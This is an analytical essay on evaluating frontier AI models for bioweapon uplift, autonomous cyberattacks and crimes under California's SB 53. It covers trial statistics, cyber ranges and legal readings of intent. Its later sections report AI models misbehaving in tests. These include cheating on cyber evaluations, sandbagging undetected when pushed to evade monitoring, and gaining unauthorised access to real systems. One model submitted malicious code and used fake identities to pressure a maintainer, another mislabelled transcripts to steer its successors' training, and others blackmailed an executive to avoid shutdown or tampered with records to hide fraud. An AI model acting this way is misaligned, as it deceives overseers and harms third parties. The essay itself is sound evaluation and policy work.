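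A third measure, the odds ratio, can make an effect look larger than it is. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval they give is for an odds ratio. By their rounded success rates, accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4. That is still a big effect, but a developer whose threshold was a fourfold increase in accuracy would wrongly conclude from the 4.16 figure that it had been met.

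Relative uplift is also sensitive to the control group's score. Anthropic's analysis for Claude Opus 4 treated uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable, and the model scored 2.53. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same model-group results would have given a ratio of 3.15. If the ±13 in the results is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the cut-off. Anthropic was right to conclude that it couldn't rule out the capability, even though the model scored below the cut-off.

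Ho and Berg questioned the upper threshold because five times the control score came to 125%, which is more than a perfect plan could score. Anthropic's alternative measure, a rise of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to reach because a perfect plan would have scored only 75 points above the control group's average. Developers can avoid this problem by running a small pilot with the control group before they set the threshold.

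### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss effects that would matter. The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there isn't one. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% on these terms, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

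The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two groups' rates, so detecting a large effect takes far fewer people. For example, detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 73 people per group.

Active Site had roughly that many. Its researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Given the control group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect that many people would find alarming.

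At most, such a trial can show that effects above a certain size are unlikely. In this one, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the models reducing the success rate, leaving it unchanged or doubling it, but not with their making success five times as likely. A developer could accurately write that the trial found no significant uplift and made a very large one improbable, but not that the models gave no uplift.

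If a company's framework requires action only when a trial finds statistically significant uplift, the company can make action less likely by recruiting fewer people. OpenAI noted in 2024 that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while a missed danger could do much more harm. A better rule would require action unless the top of the confidence interval fell below a stated limit, so that running a small trial would make action more likely.

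Such a rule requires a large trial. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, the trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any uplift is below five percentage points.

### What the control group may use

Foundation models don't count as sources under SB 53's public-information exclusion, so the closest match in a trial is a control group that can use any public resource except AI. Active Site's trial came close to this, though four of its 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI tools. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

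Even so, its control group could read online forums but not post questions on them, and could not email anyone. In RAND's 2024 trial, nobody could use printed material. Library books are public information, so a control group that cannot use them may do worse than the statute's baseline implies, and the trial may overstate the uplift that counts under the statute.

If the control group can use older AI models, the trial measures how much the new release adds to the models people already have, which is a different question from the statute's. That difference can also be almost impossible to detect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 9% with last year's model and 10% with the new one. A trial needs about 430 people per group to detect the rise from 5% to 10%, but about 13,500 per group to detect the rise from 9% to 10%. A developer that chose the comparison with older models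 could be nearly certain of a null result.

Anthropic compares its models with the internet because, it says, the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. That was reasonable when few people used chatbots. Today the easiest alternative for many novices is a free AI model, so the same reasoning would lead to a control group that uses one, which is not the control group that best fits the statute.

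Trials can answer both questions if they have three groups. In a trial described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants wrote virology protocols. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, reports an average of 11.6 critical failures with the internet alone, 6.5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group therefore averaged about seven fewer failures than the internet-only group, but only about two fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the same card, reports an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best group.

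A fourth group, given the best public documents and no AI, would help with the exclusion itself. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, and the models' advantage disappeared, with the control group scoring 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers suspect that participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for information. This is weak evidence, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But if they are right, some of the uplift in other tasks may have come from helping people find public documents. If the model group still had an advantage over the fourth group, it would be much harder to attribute that advantage to public information.

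### Why trials are rare and soon out of date

Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and the results came out the following February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. RAND's cyber trial became outdated just as quickly. Its participants finished in January 2026, and in June *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents available in April had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Uplift is also a less useful measure when an agent can do most of the work, because the person's own performance matters less.

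A trial that found uplift is still useful evidence about newer models, since they are unlikely to be less helpful unless their safeguards are stronger. A null result goes out of date much faster, so a developer that relies on one from last year for this year's model needs to explain why the improvements since then don't matter.

Researchers may be able to update old trials cheaply by giving a new model the decisions that past participants got wrong and checking its advice, though this can't show whether a novice would have understood or followed it. Better evidence on how test scores relate to practical success would also help. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced funding in October 2026 for research on how well AI benchmark scores track real laboratory abilities.

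Trials that use dangerous material raise an ethical problem because they teach it to the participants. OpenAI limited its 2024 trial to 100 people partly for this reason. It also required background checks and confidentiality agreements, and based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. But small groups make it easier to miss an effect, and recruiting 430 people per group for each new model would soon expose thousands of people to sensitive information. Background checks also exclude the sort of people the trial is meant to represent.

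Harmless proxies avoid most of this, which is one reason Active Site could recruit more people. It still needed approval from an ethics board, and a panel that included virologists and national security experts had to authorise publication. Two funders each had a seat on that panel. One was the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together major AI developers. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

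Cost is a further obstacle. In a version of Active Site's trial with two groups of 430 people, each person would attend 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 134,000 hours. At $20 an hour, participants' time alone would cost almost $2.7 million, excluding laboratory costs. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with running a trial of this kind.

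Outsiders often can't judge how close a trial came to the real task. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking guide, and Anthropic's system card doesn't show how far a plan that scored 63% was from one that would work. Keeping such details secret is reasonable, but a developer could safely report its sample size, confidence interval, control group's tools and known breaches of the rules without revealing any tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, recommends stating what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to detect. It also warns that control participants may use AI after hours, and that people who know each other may share information.

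## Testing for cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure

Uplift trials fit SB 53's weapons provision, which concerns the help a model gives. They fit its cyberattack provision poorly because that provision covers only attacks a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. California's vetoed SB 1047 also covered written instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure, and the EU's Code of Practice covers help for human attackers whether or not they target infrastructure.

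Testers assessing the risk of an attack on a water company would run different experiments under each legal text. Under SB 1047, they could have asked the model for written instructions and checked whether a human team could follow them in a replica of the company's control system. Under SB 53, they would give the model a goal and let it work alone. Under the EU Code, they would have reason to run that test and also an uplift trial like RAND's, which covered people at several skill levels and three complete attacks.

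SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention infrastructure, so an attack on a bank counts as much as one on a power grid if it does enough harm. An attack that blacked out a city for two days might not count if a court excluded lost business income from the damage total.

Because of the casualty figure, a developer looking for ways a cyberattack could hurt more than 50 people still has to consider hospitals, chemical plants and water treatment, even though the act names none of them. An attack that affects only data rarely injures anyone directly. In NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

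### From single challenges to industrial systems

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a test system to retrieve hidden text. The UK's AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). The tasks are easy to mark, but each tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps in the right order.

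Other tests use flaws in real software. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, gives the model only an objective to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's makers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives results for a set of short tasks and for CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a long operation and recover from setbacks.

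Cyber ranges are simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A model solves it by gaining administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

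Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. In May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

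| Test | What the model attacks | Results | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI's narrow tasks, expert tier** | Single weaknesses in test systems | GPT-5.5: 71.4%. Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6% | Digital Watch |
| **Atomic Challenges** | 22 short, well-defined tasks | GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once | Irregular |
| **ExploitBench** | Known flaws in real software | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | OpenAI |
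| **FrontierCyber** | 226 objectives on real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra: 86 solved. GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 | Irregular |
| **CyScenarioBench** | 10 multi-stage scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 59% average success. GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | Irregular |
| **The Last Ones** | A weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | AISI |
| **Zero Energy** | A hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Constantin |
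| **Cooling Tower** | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |

### Reading the scores

Many older tests are now too easy. Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. AISI uses its narrow tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't measure their horizons precisely because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

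This makes it difficult to set a numerical threshold, such as METR's illustrative one of 50% reliability on eight-hour challenges. Both models exceed that on AISI's longest tasks, though few of those tasks have human timings. Yet both failed about three in ten attempts at tasks in AISI's expert tier. A task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model, so a company could choose tasks of the stated length that its model happened to perform poorly on.

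After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned that the test might have leaked into the training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so its ability was real even if the 100% score was unreliable.

FrontierCyber leaves models more room to improve, as neither Astra nor Sol solved any of its Elite challenges. Irregular graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%), though it did best on the Easy ones (63%). A threshold such as "solves a third of Hard challenges" would therefore be less meaningful than it sounds.

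Test results also differ for well-protected systems. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts found that it could break through a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also solved Zero Energy, a hardened network. These findings can all be true, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But OpenAI's Critical threshold uses the word, so a company's choice of target could determine whether its model crosses a similar threshold.

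Small numbers of attempts add uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. This uncertainty matters less for a legal assessment than it might seem, because attackers can retry.

Attacks on industrial systems are the cyberattacks most likely to injure people, but they are among those that public tests cover least. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower in April, AISI acknowledged that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The three later successes show that a model can complete one such attack, but plants differ in their equipment and layout. Zero Energy, despite its name, doesn't test these attacks, because it simulates a company's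 office and research network with no industrial plant.

### What simulations leave out

Real companies have people who watch for intruders and respond to them. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team or incident response.

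Even mediocre detection could make a large difference to a long attack. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and defenders have a 3% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. If those chances are independent, its success rate falls to

0.60 × 0.97^32 ≈ 23%.

Models may be slower to learn to avoid detection than to learn other attack skills. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100% in both network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though evasion had the most room for improvement. A range with active defenders might therefore separate models that look equally capable on a range without defenders.

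Some of Zero Energy's other features made it easier to attack than a real network. AISI had to turn off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons, used software updates from before September 2026, and gave the models a better starting position than it intended. Other features may have made it harder. The network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in large organisations. It also had no cloud services, which most companies depend on and which could help attackers or defenders.

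Testing real systems with their owner's permission is one way to check how far these differences matter. AISI asked models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, a live system run by security specialists, and several found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had discovered. The most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they were not authorized to see. AISI's engineers then fixed the flaws.

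Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI says that limits on steps, time or spending used to make little difference because older models soon got stuck, but newer ones keep making progress. No model in AISI's tests solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded only failures. AISI allowed up to 100 million and thought performance would probably have kept improving with more. Its time-horizon estimates use a cap of only 2.5 million, which keeps the results comparable over time but makes them a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

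More computing time is cheap compared with the damage from a billion-dollar attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts, and an attacker could direct each one at a different company at the same time. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists a "series of cyberattacks" among the harms that bill covered. Under SB 53, hundreds of linked break-ins might not count as a single incident, and testing one agent on one network can't determine whether they would.

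A model's conduct can also make its scores misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers need to read the records of successful runs. Low scores need checking too. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a surprising failure less reassuring, although it doesn't show that Astra deliberately underperformed in its cyber tests.

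### Testing without human help

Zero Energy comes close to the situation described in SB 53. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they planned the attack, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. But people had chosen the target, supplied a computer with network access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In The Last Ones, the model began with a foothold inside the company. Testers who count only interventions during a run will miss this earlier help, which could include the hardest part of a real attack.

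OpenAI's Critical rating also requires a model to work largely alone, but OpenAI's evidence for this is less clear. The attacks on the hardened browser and operating system came from "expert-led assessments", and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts guided the model. Constantin reports that AISI's later results support the rating. Those results are better evidence of autonomy because AISI described what the models received.

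A more informative test would vary how much humans are involved and report the success rate at each level. The figures below are invented. Each row represents 20 attempts at the same simulated attack, with human participants of similar skill.

| What the people do | Attacks completed | Legal text to which the result is most relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a goal, then leave it alone | 6 | SB 53 |
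| Approve or reject its plans at three points, without giving advice | 6 | SB 53, if the approvals are not meaningful oversight |
| Give up to three hints when it gets stuck | 11 | EU Code; early warning under SB 53 |
| Direct the model throughout | 16 | EU Code |
| Carry out the attack themselves, using the model's written instructions | 9 | SB 1047 and the EU Code |
| Carry out the attack themselves, without a model | 8 | Baseline for the human-led rows |

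A developer that published only the top row would report a success rate of 30%. Directing the model raised people's success rate from 40% to 80%, which is more important for the EU Code. Written instructions added almost nothing, which would have been the most relevant result under SB 1047. The results with hints suggest that the model is close to managing more attacks alone, but with so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 11 successes could easily be chance.

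To learn how much a hint helped, rather than just how many were given, testers can restart the run several times from just before the hint and withhold it. If the model usually succeeds anyway, the hint was unnecessary, but if it usually fails, the person who gave the hint made a real contribution, however brief.

Testing a model without human help can reveal a lot about human-directed attacks, but only if the model succeeds. A model that can break into a network alone can presumably do so for a criminal who gives it a goal, and AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve its results. A model that fails alone might still be very useful to a skilled hacker, but AISI didn't measure that kind of help in Zero Energy. A developer could therefore start with the autonomous test and run the more expensive human trial if the model fails, or if the developer needs to know how much the model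 adds to what people can already do.

Many real attacks fall between the top and middle rows of the table. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes AI carrying out much of an intrusion while humans intervene only for critical decisions. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so tests against poorly defended networks remain relevant even though the best models now solve harder tests.

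On a literal reading, SB 53's provision doesn't cover attacks in which a criminal supervises the model. A court might instead decide that oversight is "meaningful" only if it could prevent harm, so an accomplice's approval wouldn't count. That reading suits the act's purpose, but the text also excludes conduct with meaningful human "intervention" or "supervision", and a criminal can provide both. Until a court decides, a developer will be better prepared for either reading if it reports results at several levels of human involvement rather than a single score.

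### From access to damage

A model solves Zero Energy when it gains administrative control, even though it hasn't deleted a file, stolen any money or stopped a machine. An attacker with that control could do serious damage, but how much depends on what the network contains and how quickly its owner can recover. The same intrusion could cause very different losses at two companies if only one kept backups that the attacker couldn't reach.

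If an attack causes too few casualties to meet SB 53's threshold, it must cause $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, which AGORA's text defines only as "tangible or intangible". Machinery that an attacker ruins is clearly tangible property. Stolen cryptocurrency is probably the simplest intangible example, because the owner no longer has it and it has a market price. Permanently deleted data should also count, though its value is harder to establish.

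Copied data is a harder case. An attacker would probably want to copy data from a company like the one in Zero Energy, which does sensitive commercial research. The company would still have its files after the theft, but it could argue that it had lost the secrecy that made them valuable, and American law commonly treats trade secrets as property. A developer could reply that the loss depends on what the thief does next, since a secret that nobody uses may keep most of its value. Testing whether a model can copy the files wouldn't settle that argument.

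Testers could learn more by continuing the simulation after the model gains access. They could fill the network with dummy files, place backups in a separately protected area and ask a recovery team to restore the system. They could then measure how much data the model destroyed, whether it reached the backups and how long the company was unable to operate. Analysts need figures like these to estimate a loss in dollars.

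For an industrial system, the simulation would also have to include the physical process. Many plants have safety equipment that works separately from the main controls and shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Operators may also be able to take over by hand. A model that gains control of the main computer might therefore cause an expensive shutdown but not an explosion. To tell these outcomes apart, testers would need to simulate the safety equipment and the operators, and record whether the process leaves its safe limits.

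## Testing for crimes by an AI acting alone and for loss of control

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, conduct without meaningful human oversight counts only if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes theft by false pretense (getting someone's property by lying), so the clause covers a good deal of fraud.

All four crimes depend partly on the offender's state of mind. A traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase by mistake has taken someone else's property but hasn't stolen it. A hacking test can stop once the model gains access, but a test for theft also has to distinguish stealing from taking something by mistake. Nobody agrees on what would count as a model's state of mind.

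### Whose intent counts

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this kind of rule the "Fictive Approach". Under this approach, an AI breaks the law if it does something that would be illegal for a human. Legislators don't have to give AI systems legal duties or personhood for this to work. People already reason this way about the King of England, whose acts they can call unlawful even if nobody can prosecute him.

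SB 53 doesn't specify whether the imagined human has a guilty mind. Suppose an unsupervised billing agent demands payment from 500 customers and collects $3 million that they don't owe. A court could read the clause in three ways, and a test would need to produce different evidence for each.

| Reading | What the test must record | Did the billing agent commit theft? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore intent** | What the model did and what happened as a result | Yes, even if the company's billing records were wrong |
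| **Infer intent from behaviour** | What the model had seen, what else it could have done, whether it hid anything, and how its behaviour changes when testers change the facts | Yes, if it kept demanding money after reading that the debts were paid |
| **Ask what a human would have intended** | Everything the model was told and could see, in a form that people can judge | Yes, if a human with the same records would have known that the debts were paid |

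Ignoring intent makes testing easier, because a program can check whether the money moved. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should use objective standards for AI, because today's AI agents don't have intentions as humans do and rules that depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. For the crimes in SB 53, though, ignoring intent would turn honest mistakes into theft. A sales chatbot that got a product's specifications wrong and took the customer's money would be a thief, although a human who made the same mistake would have committed no crime. Courts also can't ignore the mind entirely, because the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, requires "a voluntary act", as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) notes.

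Inferring intent requires a more careful experiment. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) recounts an argument that a system programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions could have a guilty mind. That argument suits older, rule-based AI better than language models, which have no parts labelled as beliefs, desires or intentions. Testers can instead change one fact and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

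Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether the consequences of a label changed how models graded other models' transcripts. In each transcript, a model had refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the grader that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that developers would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant", the figure fell to 3.3%, with the same transcripts and correct answer. This is good evidence that the wrong labels served a purpose. Mislabelling a transcript isn't a crime, but the same design could show whether a model lies to customers because the lie brings in money.

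Asking what a human would have intended fits the words of the act best. Testers would have to keep a full record of the information the model had, so that lawyers or mock jurors could judge what a person in its place would have known. O'Keefe warns that this comparison will become strained as AI agents do things that no human can, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves. The problem has already come up in a July 2026 test by the UK's AISI, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A court would have to decide whether to compare the agents to one human or several.

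SB 53 currently relies on a comparison with an imagined human, but legislators could avoid this by writing rules for AI itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a separate legal fiction, "Operational Agency", for systems that act independently but aren't legal persons. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also suggests that lawmakers may need to amend the law, because concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI.

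Recent incidents show how much the readings can differ. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to it. If a model had taken money, a human in its place could have pleaded an honest mistake, while a court that ignored intent would have called it theft.

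Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test would be harder to excuse. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the moment before the model submitted the code and simulated what followed. The researchers added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. After 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

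The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Criminal law has a similar concept called wilful blindness, which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes as someone avoiding the truth because they suspect that knowing it would get them into more trouble. A human who reasoned as Mythos 5 did would probably struggle to convince a jury that they had made an honest mistake.

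### Why capability tests are not enough

Any leading model can write a threatening email or a false invoice, so a capability test for extortion or fraud would reveal little about which models are dangerous. The danger also depends on a model's propensity to misbehave, which AISI considers much harder to measure than capability. More capable models aren't necessarily more inclined to misbehave, and AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat in AISI's hacking tests. AISI thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal.

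Limited capability can still hide a bad propensity. In the follow-up to the July test, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, so both scored 0%. Judging by their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 therefore seems more likely to attack if someone removes the obstacles or gives it better tools.

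Rare behaviour is also difficult to rule out. If a model commits no crime in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a single crime, and a model at that rate would commit about 100 crimes in a million unsupervised tasks. The result would also apply only to situations like the ones tested.

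### What the nearest tests have found

A model can commit a crime because someone told it to, or because the crime helps it reach an assigned lawful goal. It might also commit one when neither its instructions nor its assigned goal calls for it. These cases require different safeguards, so combining them in a single "crime rate" would make the result hard to interpret.

Researchers have tested something close to each of them. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) had simulated criminals ask models to carry out crimes taken from US court cases. Lynch and colleagues simulated a startup founder who wanted to hide a payment from investors. AISI gave models a hacking challenge in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. In Anthropic's best-known 2025 scenario, a model that managed a company's email could blackmail an executive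 to try to avoid being shut down.

| Test | What the model was asked to do | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ANCHOR** | Commit a crime | 300 direct requests, 30 longer conversations; eight models | Models refused 5% to 100% of direct requests; none held out against a persistent user |
| **Fraud cover-up** | Help a founder close a company and tidy its records | 20 runs per model | Tampering with records ranged from 0 of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
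| **AISI, July 2026** | Solve a hacking challenge with internet access | 122 runs; seven models | Unsanctioned acts in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **AISI's follow-up** | Solve a simulated challenge with a stated target | 100 scenarios; eight models | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider: Mythos 5 60%, GPT-6 Astra 32%, six others 0% to 8% |
| **Anthropic's blackmail scenario, 2025** | Manage a company's email | Fictional company; models from several developers | Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs |

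In ANCHOR, the direct requests are closer to SB 53's clause than the longer conversations are. The simulated criminal needed about 20 turns on average with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had refused every direct request. A person that closely involved might count as supervising the model. The clause fits better when criminals give an order and leave the AI to carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent whose owners tell it to find people with recent cryptocurrency gains and extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old, gathers his personal data, threatens him and collects $90,000 without further help. This is clearly extortion by a largely unsupervised AI, but the agent would need more than 11,000 such victims to pass $1 billion, and the single-incident rule might still exclude those crimes.

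Song and Qi also found that agents often built more than the user had asked for, such as a whole payment system when the user wanted a secure transfer. This finding is more relevant to the clause than the refusal rates are, because it concerns what a model adds without direction. However, one AI model scored the results and another simulated the applications, so nobody showed that the criminal schemes would work.

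In the fraud scenario, the founder gave instructions throughout, so SB 53's clause on unsupervised crime probably wouldn't apply. The test is more useful for the mental-state problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder without mentioning fraud in its reasoning. In another, it noticed that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The second run shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the first, a distinction that a human accused of fraud would also make in court.

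The July test gave the models a lawful goal that an attack might help them achieve. AISI never told any model to deceive people. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so the conduct took place without much oversight. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that missing monitoring was the common failure in this and other recent incidents. The attack failed because a human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. If a human had done this, it would probably count as an attempted cyberattack rather than any of the four older crimes, so prosecutors wouldn't need to prove an intent to steal.

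The blackmail scenario is the closest of these tests to an unprompted crime, because nobody asked for a threat. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests. That progress may not extend to other forms of extortion, such as demanding money from thousands of strangers.

Hardly any tests cover murder or assault. One of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios involved murder, but none of the tests in the table covers assault. One reason is that software needs a physical means of hurting people. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine AI agents that take over a self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge to kill a politician. A test relevant to SB 53 would have to simulate something larger, such as a fleet of vehicles or a hospital's equipment, and record whether the model went ahead after learning that people would be hurt.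 There is also less evidence about theft by a model acting alone than the fraud results suggest, because the model in the fraud scenario was helping a human hide money he had already taken.

### How contrived the scenarios are

Researchers often design these scenarios to produce bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models, so they warn that differences between models may partly reflect how hard they searched. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the models had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

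A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better, because it may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of the follow-up runs, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real situations. For newer Claude models, the attack rate may be too low, since they attacked far less than Mythos 5 but also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether these models had become safer or only better at spotting the test.

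Results from a more realistic test give the objection some support. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found that the models couldn't reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and they found no confirmed sabotage by any of them. But these models were older than Mythos 5 and had a different task, so realism may not explain the better result.

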